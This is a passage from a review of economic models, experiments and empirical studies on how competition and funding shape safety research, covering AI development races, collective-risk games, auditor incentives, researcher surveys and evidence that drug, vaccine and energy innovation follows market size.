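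To see what their main theorem implies, suppose that a year at full speed adds 20 per cent to a firm's own profits and takes 15 per cent from its rival's, and that safety advances half as fast. Profits then grow by about 5 per cent a year if both firms race and 2.5 per cent if both keep to the threshold. If the risk above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on its size:

- Below 2.5 per cent a year, the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs them.
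- Between 2.5 and 10 per cent, they may either race or pace themselves.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot.

In the middle range both firms would rather pace themselves, but neither can achieve this alone. Against a rival that always races, slowing down lowers a firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points a year and avoids danger only until the rival overtakes it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced. But if each firm expects the other to hold back, both can do so, because if either raced, the other would too.

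Restraint also has to start early enough. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, one limit would fall from 2.5 to 1 per cent and the other from 10 to 4 per cent. Money for safety research could therefore both reduce the danger directly and make it easier for companies to wait.

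The firms in this model count only their own profits. In the example above, they would race at a risk of 2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over ten years, even if the disaster would kill everyone. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace themselves if they also counted society's losses.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can race unseen on internal models may have a lasting lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the rival finds out soon enough, so Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who report on unreleased models. Such information helps firms enforce restraint when they can watch each other and respond. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once, so they can't use information this way, which explains why the two papers seem to contradict each other.

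### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the separate pressures that make companies race. In the model, three companies already have AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and they compete to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each decides how much of its compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. The first to finish doesn't always win the commercial prize, but a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55 per cent of the time.

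Delay is useful in this model because safety researchers learn more before each new capability arrives. Gan calculates how much one month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the race, before a company will accept it. The answer is 8.3 percentage points, in three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less.
- Shared hazard accounts for 0.50 points, because a catastrophe would ruin three companies and each counts only its own loss.
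- The contest accounts for the other 7.5 points, because finishing earlier takes the prize from rivals.

If one rule set the same research share for all three companies to maximise their joint profit, only the 0.25 points would remain. The difference in speed is enormous:

| | Compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
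| Companies choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If the companies first have to count the full danger from their own research while still competing, the risk drops from 75 to 33 per cent, and the contest explains only 39 per cent of the gap. The two estimates average 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the race starts with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

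Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then chose the contest strength that would produce that share, so even these averages don't estimate what drives real companies.

In the model, safety requirements also work poorly without a limit on speed. If every company had to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but the companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving no compute for customers. Companies in the model lose no revenue by doing this because they earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model probably overstates how far a real company could raise its research share.

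It is unclear whether rivals would follow if one company slowed down. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of the companies' value. Under the main assumptions, they ignore a small slowdown and only partly follow a large one.

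### Whether customers or capability research should pay for safety

A company required to do more safety research would still have to take the compute from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulated company that puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers.

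Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay progress. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, though people also spend longer exposed to each level of danger. Customers lose too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research ends.

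The better source of compute depends on how much of this freed compute customers can use. If they would have more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the research ends, they lose a lot by waiting and should give up compute now. If they would have less, the company should cut capability research as well. Gan mainly assumes that customers would get 95 per cent. If equipment built for training couldn't serve them, they would stay at 45 per cent, and the answer would reverse.

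The 63.5 per cent threshold rises as the regulator asks customers to give up more service, because each further cut hurts them more. The result also reverses if capability research starts with more than about 64 per cent of the compute, so that cutting research causes a smaller loss than cutting service. Gan cites one AI company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. On those figures, cutting capability research would cause the smaller loss.

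In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of their service over 18 months. That would be enough for a constant safety share of about 15 per cent. Using more of it early is better, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Among the rules that Gan tested, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the 51 per cent figure by less than one percentage point.

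All these hazards are assumptions. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan added the 25 per cent case. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan used the same group's judgement that a system of government risk limits could cut the danger from 75 to 40 per cent, and treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause. The fall to 51 per cent therefore depends on that judgement being right.

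### What nobody has tested

Nobody has tested these models against the behaviour of real developers, or measured how much a company's chance of winning rises when it moves money from safety to speed, or how much its rivals then cut their own safety work. The models also assume that safety and speed compete for the same resources, but some research, such as training on people's preferences, improves both. A good test would compare several companies' safety spending before and after a change in competition that they did not cause, such as a government blocking a merger.

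## Experiments and surveys on paying to avoid a shared disaster

Most of the models above assume that people consider only their own gains and losses. Experimenters can test this by giving people money, threatening to take it away, and seeing how much they pay to prevent the loss.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put players into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had not paid in, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, players had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing all the money they had left, depending on the treatment.

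A fair share of the target is €20. On average, a player could expect to go home with:

| Chance of disaster if the group falls short | Everyone pays a fair share | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

Groups that refused to pay could expect to keep more money on average when the risk was 10 per cent, but less when it was 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, only about half of the groups reached the target. That figure comes from *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the 90 per cent game as its baseline and then gave players unequal wealth. One likely reason for failure is that players who pay into a fund that falls short can lose the rest of their money as well, so those who doubt that others will pay have a reason to hold back.

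The 10 per cent result is weak evidence about existential risk, where far more is at stake. A player could lose at most €40, so removing a 10 per cent risk was worth at most €4.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Milinski's players knew exactly how much money would prevent the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the amount. They ran 40 games at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, each with ten students. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

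| What the students knew | Chips pledged by the group | Chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 150 chips and the loss is €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold is 150, the loss is uncertain | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold is between 100 and 200, the loss is €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold and loss are both uncertain | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

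When the threshold was 150, a student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who bought none could expect to lose €15, because the group would fall short. Buying was therefore in each student's own interest as long as the others bought too. The two groups that failed each had one member who broke a pledge.

An uncertain threshold removes this incentive. Once a group has bought its 100 cheap chips, each further chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The lower risk and the €0.05 payment are together worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group. Everyone gains if everyone buys, but each student saves money by letting the others buy. About four fifths of the students in these two treatments bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

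The students were still more generous than the theory predicts. Selfish players would have bought no chips, but the most common choice was to buy ten, probably because ten cost only €1.

Research on catastrophic risk is usually closer to the case where the threshold is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg mention antibiotic use, which may cause resistance once it passes some unknown level. Nobody knows how much AI safety research would be enough either. But the collapse in cooperation also depends on the prices in the game. If a €1 chip had been worth more than €10 to the group, it would have been worth more than €1 to the buyer, who would have bought it whatever the others did. The United States is in that position with the $1 billion project described earlier.

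In other experiments, too, groups avoided a known threshold and crossed an uncertain one, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. People still paid more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups in a similar game did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, although committed free riders didn't change their behaviour.

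### Leaving something for the next group

In all these games, the people who pay are also the people who benefit. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues used a game in which holding back benefited only later groups. A group of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. There was an 80 per cent chance that another group would follow.

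Even so, 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. This wasn't enough to save the pools. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a full pool, and no full pool reached the fourth group.

In a second version, the five members voted on how much each would take, and everyone received the median vote. All 20 pools lasted to the end of the game. Selfish players would have voted to empty the pool, so voting worked only because most people were not selfish. If 68 per cent of people are willing to hold back and groups form at random, 15 per cent of groups consist entirely of such people, but 81 per cent have a majority of them. Voting also made people more generous, since nobody had to fear that others would take more. The share who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88 per cent, which would give 99 per cent of groups a majority of people willing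 to hold back.

Voting preserved the pool reliably only when it bound everyone. In a third version of the experiment, Hauser and colleagues bound three members to a vote among themselves and let the other two take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations with full voting, but only 1.5 per cent did with partial voting. Taxes are similar to full voting, because taxpayers can't opt out when a legislature decides to fund research. Agreements between countries are closer to partial voting, which Hauser and colleagues compare to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which did not bind every country.

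How much people had to give up mattered more than the chance that another group would benefit. Under voting, lowering the safe limit by 10 units made a pool about 15 percentage points less likely to survive, while lowering the chance that another group would follow by 10 percentage points reduced survival by only about 5 points.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with 415 new players and a safe limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, while others knew only that it was between 30 and 50. Whether or not players knew the limit, voting preserved the pools, which often ran out without it.

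This seems to contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, who found that uncertainty ruined cooperation. The results probably differ because their students had a selfish reason to pay only when the threshold was certain. In the game with later groups, players never had a selfish reason to cooperate, so uncertainty had less effect. People also have little selfish reason to pay for research that mainly protects future people, so better forecasts of the danger may not persuade anyone who doesn't already care about them.

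### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of the behavioural predictions of the race models described earlier, using pairs of players. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk rose with their own unsafe choices. For a player who always chose unsafe development, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

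Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe development even at the 90 per cent maximum.

The positive findings come from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. In the fullest regression, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back because each expects the other to respond.

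The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker. If both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. For players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

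The experiment also limited the harm from a setback to the player who had taken the risk, so the results don't show how players would treat a danger to everyone.

### How much small stakes and student players matter

The stakes in all these games are tiny. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could lose at most €20 in the disaster. Balmford and colleagues, whose players could earn at most $1 on top of a $0.75 fee, argue that the size of the stakes has little effect on behaviour, but the games they compare theirs with also used small sums. Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction, since an executive has more to lose in a catastrophe than a student does, but also more to gain from going ahead.

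Using students as participants is a smaller problem, because other groups of people behave similarly in some of the games. According to Evonomics, an online economics magazine, Hauser and colleagues recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Lohse and Waichman (2020) ran a laboratory version, described in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, and groups there also rarely provided for later groups when left to themselves. Letting players punish members of their own group helped only partly. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which one member of each group of three had to speak for future generations, and the groups then left more for them.

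A more serious limitation is that the players decide for themselves, with their own money, while managers answer to shareholders and ministers answer to voters. The games are therefore better evidence about which rules help people cooperate than about how much any real institution would pay. Three results have each appeared in more than one experiment: unregulated groups fail to provide for later groups, binding votes succeed, and uncertain thresholds do damage. Nobody has yet repeated the AI race experiment.

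### Who pays the judge

Money can also affect what experts report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with real companies and penalties in Gujarat, a state in western India, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of proper measurements, so evidently many auditors didn't take all the measurements. The state could strike off dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but these safeguards hadn't solved the problem.

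All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. For a random half of them, the experimenters changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the full cost of measurement.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

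Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest auditors, caused the false reports. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if nobody rechecked their work.

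Pollution measurements are also much easier to recheck than judgments about catastrophic risk. A second team can measure the same chimney a week or two later, but nobody can check in the same way whether a laboratory was right to call a pathogen experiment safe, or whether an evaluator hired by an AI company was right about the dangers of a new model.

A cheaper remedy is to tell readers who paid for the research. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied each trial's quality and stated funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. Doctors discounted company-funded trials whether the methods were good or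 bad, so disclosure also reduced the influence of sound research.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had players estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the player guessed too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The players didn't discount the advice enough, so they guessed worse than players who weren't told about the conflict. However, an adviser in a one-off game has no reputation to protect, while a scientist who exaggerates may lose the trust of colleagues.

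### What people say they want funded

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed about 2,500 members of the public and students in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Most thought that humanity should prevent it, but they didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that a small part of humanity survives. More participants considered it uniquely bad when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Public support for preventing large disasters may therefore not lead to special support for research on existential risk.

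AI researchers are worried enough to want more safety research. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more or much more priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a share of 70 per cent in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The title of AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that researchers were still worried.

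Respondents give up nothing by asking for more priority. The question leaves out who would pay and which research would lose money, and some of them could expect to receive the extra funds themselves.

Wording can also change the answers greatly. *Thousands of AI Authors* asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The median dates were 69 years apart, according to a review of such surveys in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Estimates of extinction risk are steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that four versions of that question got similar answers in 2023. The median was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022, although AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions another survey that asked a similar question and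 found 2 per cent.

Many of these researchers work on the technology that they consider dangerous. The surveys don't show why, but Nathan and Hyams asked about motives in 15 long interviews for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022). About half of the interviewees worked on AI and half on biotechnology, many held senior positions, and four fifths were in the United States. Nathan and Hyams recruited many of the interviewees through personal contacts and don't claim that the sample is representative.

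The interviewees saw economic incentives as the main influence on research culture. Several said that technical work pays best and so attracts the best problem-solvers. One described experts who move to Washington to work on policy and then return to California for the salaries. Money could also encourage caution. One interviewee argued that a company that sold the DNA for a deadly virus would be ruined if someone released the virus. Companies that handle about 80 per cent of DNA orders belong to a largely voluntary scheme to govern the trade.

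But the interviewees also described a strong curiosity that had little to do with pay. A senior AI researcher found policy questions "boring and distressing" and preferred to build things. Many said their colleagues cared less about policy than they did. They may have been right, since people who care about policy are more likely to agree to such an interview, or they may have misjudged their colleagues.

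One interviewee wanted more research into predicting what a piece of DNA does from its sequence alone, which could help DNA companies recognise dangerous orders. The interviewee said so few people work on this because funders prefer "sexier" projects, such as new materials, because the work may be very boring, and because scientists avoid problems that others have failed to solve for years.

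## Statistical studies of whether research follows money

The scientists Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought money shapes what people study. Economists have tested this with records of drugs, vaccines and patents. Good products create their own markets, so the better studies use events that changed the market but not the science, such as a baby boom, a new law or a naval blockade.

### What the theory predicts

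*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that guide inventors. The market-size effect draws them towards products with more paying customers, and the price effect draws them towards scarce products, which sell for more. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one product can replace another.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied this to clean and dirty energy. Each scientist in their model works on whichever technology promises more profit. That is clean technology if the following product is above 1:

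*η* × *p*^(1/(1−α)) × *L* × *A*

Each letter except α is a ratio of clean to dirty: *η* for the chance that research succeeds, *p* for the price of the energy, *L* for the number of workers who would use the improved machines, and *A* for how advanced the technology already is. The constant α measures how much production relies on machines.

Suppose that research is equally likely to succeed in both fields, α is 1/3, and dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean technology. Suppose also that buyers switch easily between the two, so that a 1 per cent change in relative prices changes relative purchases by 3 per cent. The price term is then 2, because clean energy is scarcer, and it cancels the *A* term of 0.5. Relative pay therefore depends only on market size, *L*, which is about 0.4 because most workers are in the dirty sector. Clean research pays only 40 per cent as much as dirty research,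 so all the scientists work on dirty technology, which widens the gap. Once dirty technology is four times as advanced, clean research pays 16 per cent as much.

Without government action, this economy ends in an "environmental disaster", a state from which the environment never recovers. A subsidy can prevent it by making clean research more profitable. In the example, the subsidy would have to raise those profits by about 150 per cent at first, but by more than 500 per cent once the gap had grown to four. The government could end the subsidy after clean technology took the lead, because the market-size effect would then favour clean research. A temporary subsidy is enough only if clean energy is a close substitute for dirty energy and the environment is in good enough condition when the subsidy starts. If clean energy is a weaker substitute, the government has to intervene permanently.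 If people need both kinds together, they can avoid disaster only by ending economic growth.

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, argues more generally that the market sends too many researchers towards technologies that harm outsiders and towards those with high markups, meaning prices far above the cost of production. He also thinks that prestige, fads and failures to coordinate distort research, but he doesn't try to measure their effects. He accepts that governments are bad at picking winners, but a government can correct for pollution or high markups without predicting which invention will succeed.

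### Drugs for an ageing population

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in the age of the American population to test the market-size effect. As the baby boomers aged, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew. Scientific progress didn't cause these changes, so they are good for isolating the effect of demand.

Acemoglu and Linn worked out how much each age group used each category of drug. They held those rates of use fixed and calculated how each category's market would change with the number and incomes of people in each group. They then compared this "potential" market with the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved. When a category's potential market grew by 1 per cent, about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs entered it. The estimate for drugs with a new active ingredient was 4 to 6 per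 cent. The results were similar when they used the markets of a wider group of rich countries, or allowed for advances in biotechnology.

The number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales. It rose by 4 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the potential market, which looks implausibly large, but in another data source the actual market also grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the potential one. The count treats all drugs in a class alike, and the additional drugs may be less useful than the ones companies would have developed anyway.

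Drug companies seem to plan for changes in market size well in advance. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet new drugs arrived when their market grew, or up to five years earlier. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responds to the demand expected 10 to 20 years ahead.

Their theoretical model also predicts what happens in very small markets. The number of new drugs per year is

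*d* × π − *r*

or zero if this is negative. Here *d* is the number of new drugs that a dollar of research produces on average, π is the yearly profit from the leading drug, and *r* is the interest rate. Suppose that a new drug costs $1 billion in research and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A yearly profit of $250 million brings a new drug every five years, and $100 million brings one every 20 years. At $50 million or less, nobody does any research, because the profit doesn't even cover the interest on the cost.

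### Vaccines and the last stage of research

Governments can enlarge a market too. In 1986 the United States protected makers of certain childhood vaccines from the cost of lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 its Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. All three policies applied to existing vaccines, but they made it more profitable to develop new ones against the same diseases.

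*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold in response to policies meant to increase vaccination. For several diseases, the additional research cost society more than it was worth, though the amounts were small. For one disease, the additional research was worth more than the increase in vaccination.

*Health Policy and Technological Change*, an earlier version of the study, found that each additional dollar of yearly revenue brought 5 to 6 cents of investment. But the increase appeared only in clinical trials, where companies test vaccines they have already invented. The study detected no increase in patents or in the laboratory work that comes before trials.

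Acemoglu suggests that companies may already have had the knowledge they needed for these six diseases. He points to Covid-19, when a huge rise in demand produced entirely new vaccines and new science. The market for Covid-19 vaccines was much larger than any Finkelstein studied, and the disease had already arrived.

### Research that takes too long to pay

An American patent normally lasts 20 years from the application. Companies usually apply before they start clinical trials, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. If a trial of a treatment for advanced cancer takes 4 years, the company has up to 16 years of protected sales, compared with at most 6 if it takes 14 years to show that a drug prevents cancer.

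Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found that this patent incentive has a powerful effect on cancer research, which favours late-stage treatment over early treatment and prevention. Acemoglu, who reports their result, reads it as evidence that researchers follow markups, and says it is the only such study he knows of. Late-stage patients differ from healthy people in other ways that affect research, such as the urgency of their need, so comparing the two groups could exaggerate the effect of patents. But the incentive follows from the law. Late-stage drugs can also command very high prices. Bristol-Myers Squibb's melanoma drug Yervoy, approved in 2011, cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months.

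### Fuel prices and clean technology

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied car patents from 80 countries, counting those for hybrid and electric vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. Where taxes made fuel more expensive, companies patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies also tended to continue with whichever kind they had worked on before, as the theory assumes.

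Acemoglu reanalysed these data, with 3,412 firms between 1986 and 2005. In the long run, fuel prices that are 1 per cent higher reduce the ratio of dirty to clean technology by 1.2 to 1.9 per cent. (One remark in his paper gives the opposite direction, but his equations and the original study agree on this one.)

Other energy studies also find that innovation responds to energy prices, and Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, call the evidence ample. One study in Acemoglu's review found that green patents surged while natural gas was expensive and declined when shale gas made it cheap. In another, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins examined air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1957 to 1993. The models became more efficient as energy prices rose, but the total amount of innovation didn't change significantly. If that is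 typical, paying more for one kind of research mostly moves effort away from other kinds.

The oldest natural experiment, from the American Civil War, may also be the cleanest. The Union navy blockaded the South and cut Britain off from American cotton. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines couldn't handle. Hanlon (2015) found a surge in spinning patents but no similar surge in weaving patents, where the change of cotton made little difference to demand.

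### How far off course the market may be

Acemoglu used estimates like these to calculate what mix of technologies would be best for society if the government could move researchers but not change prices. A figure of 45 per cent in the table means that for every 100 units of the first technology the market would produce, the best mix would include 45, with the amount of the second held constant.

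| Technologies compared | What the market gets wrong | Best ratio as a share of the market's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cures and prevention | Higher markups on cures | 43–45% |
| Dirty and clean energy | Climate damage in the United States | 44–57% |
| Dirty and clean energy | Climate damage worldwide | About 0% |
| Automation and other technology | Workers' losses when they lose their jobs | 79–82% |

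The two energy rows differ only in whose losses count. Acemoglu values the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $26 when counting only Americans' losses and at $185 when counting everyone's. A government that counted only its own citizens' losses would roughly halve the share of dirty research relative to clean, while a world government would nearly stop dirty research.

The health figures are the least reliable. Acemoglu sorted listed companies into preventive and curative groups and used their accounts to estimate average markups of 46 per cent and 170 per cent respectively. He had no data that divided research into prevention and cure, so he assumed that researchers move between the two as easily as they move between diseases. In a separate comparison of 71 medical technologies, prevention produced about 60 per cent more healthy life per dollar, which supports the general direction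 of the health figures. Acemoglu asks readers to treat all these results with "ample caution".

### Research that nobody sells

Much medical research never becomes a product, so researchers could in principle choose topics by need instead of sales. Acemoglu's data on medical articles cover 279 diseases in 193 countries between 1990 and 2019. When a disease's burden in a country rises by 1 per cent, research on it rises by only 0.11 to 0.14 per cent in the long run. Drug development rose roughly in proportion to sales. The two figures measure different things, since an article is much cheaper to produce than a drug, but they suggest that research responds far less to need than to sales.

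Patients' ability to pay also affects which diseases get researched. Acemoglu reports that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. The economist Michael Kremer has long argued that malaria gets too little research because most of its victims can't pay much for a cure.

Public money can fill some of these gaps. Acemoglu cites Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues' 2019 study of National Institutes of Health grants as evidence that government support for innovation is worthwhile. How governments spend the money also matters. He cites a study that found traditional American defence contracts became less effective over time, while contracts that let companies propose work in new areas produced more successful innovations. Another study found that top-down incentives seriously distorted Chinese academics' choice of research.

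### Academic rewards and cautious science

Academics also compete for recognition. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that this competition makes science too cautious to study existential risk well.

Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers methodically try ideas close to what they already know, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He calls a scientific community creative if it is likely to explore a wide range of ideas. Cautious scientists can also explore a wide range together if they start from very different places. In one model he discusses, scientists choose between two options without knowing which is better. If they see fewer of each other's results, the group is likely to explore more, because they don't all settle early on the same option.

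Currie builds on the philosopher Kyle Stanford's account of how science became more conservative. When science became a profession in the 19th century, scientists came to depend on their colleagues' approval. After the Second World War, they increasingly had to win grants by persuading colleagues that a project would succeed. Later, the heads of projects in large laboratories became responsible for the careers of many junior scientists, so a risky project that failed would hurt those junior scientists too.

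Currie describes further pressures on researchers. Grant applicants have to state their goals in advance, which is hard for exploratory work. The most prestigious journals usually prefer work at the core of their discipline, so researchers who combine disciplines have to publish in less prestigious journals. Scientists who take a strange idea seriously can lose their colleagues' respect, even if the idea deserves a hearing. *Nature* reported in 2017 that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students would get a permanent university post. Those odds give researchers good reason to choose safe topics.

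Currie thinks caution suits the study of existential risk badly, though he doesn't think it is bad for science in general. Many of these dangers have no precedent, so researchers can't build a theory from past cases. The dangers also involve systems that are hard to isolate and study piece by piece. A severe solar storm, for example, would disrupt satellites, trade, health care and politics all at once. Researchers may not even know which dangers to look for. Currie compares these researchers to palaeontologists, who also have little evidence but make progress by speculating freely and combining many methods.

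He presents this as an informal argument and calls his list of causes speculative. He measures neither how cautious science is nor how much each pressure contributes. He also mentions a model by Cailin O'Connor that casts doubt on whether more competition always makes science more conservative.

His argument works better for some risks than for others. Astronomers find dangerous asteroids by scanning the sky systematically, which is a cold search, and craters provide some evidence of how often large ones hit. The case for hot searches is much stronger for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, which have no record of past disasters. Even for these risks, once someone has identified a danger, much of the remaining work may be methodical testing, which academic rewards already encourage.

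Currie mentions a few attempts to change the rewards. The National Science Foundation has offered grants for "transformative" research, and the journal *PLOS ONE* publishes any study with sound methods, even if the result is unexciting. He warns that such reforms also put scientists' livelihoods at risk, and wants safety nets for those who take part.

### What carries over to rare catastrophes

The drug study was possible because people buy medicines every day and companies had brought 2,203 new non-generic drugs to market. Nobody can do a similar study of protection against a catastrophe that has never happened. The estimates also come from markets where companies already made money. In the worked example above, raising the yearly profit from $10 million to $40 million would produce no new drugs, because both figures are below the $50 million that companies need to start. A government that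 gave a small reward for protective research and saw no response could wrongly conclude that money doesn't influence research.

Patents make the problem worse. Suppose a company develops a drug for a kind of pandemic that strikes once a century on average, and the patent has ten years left when the drug is ready. The chance that the pandemic strikes before the patent expires is about 10 per cent. Even then, the government may force the company to sell the drug cheaply.

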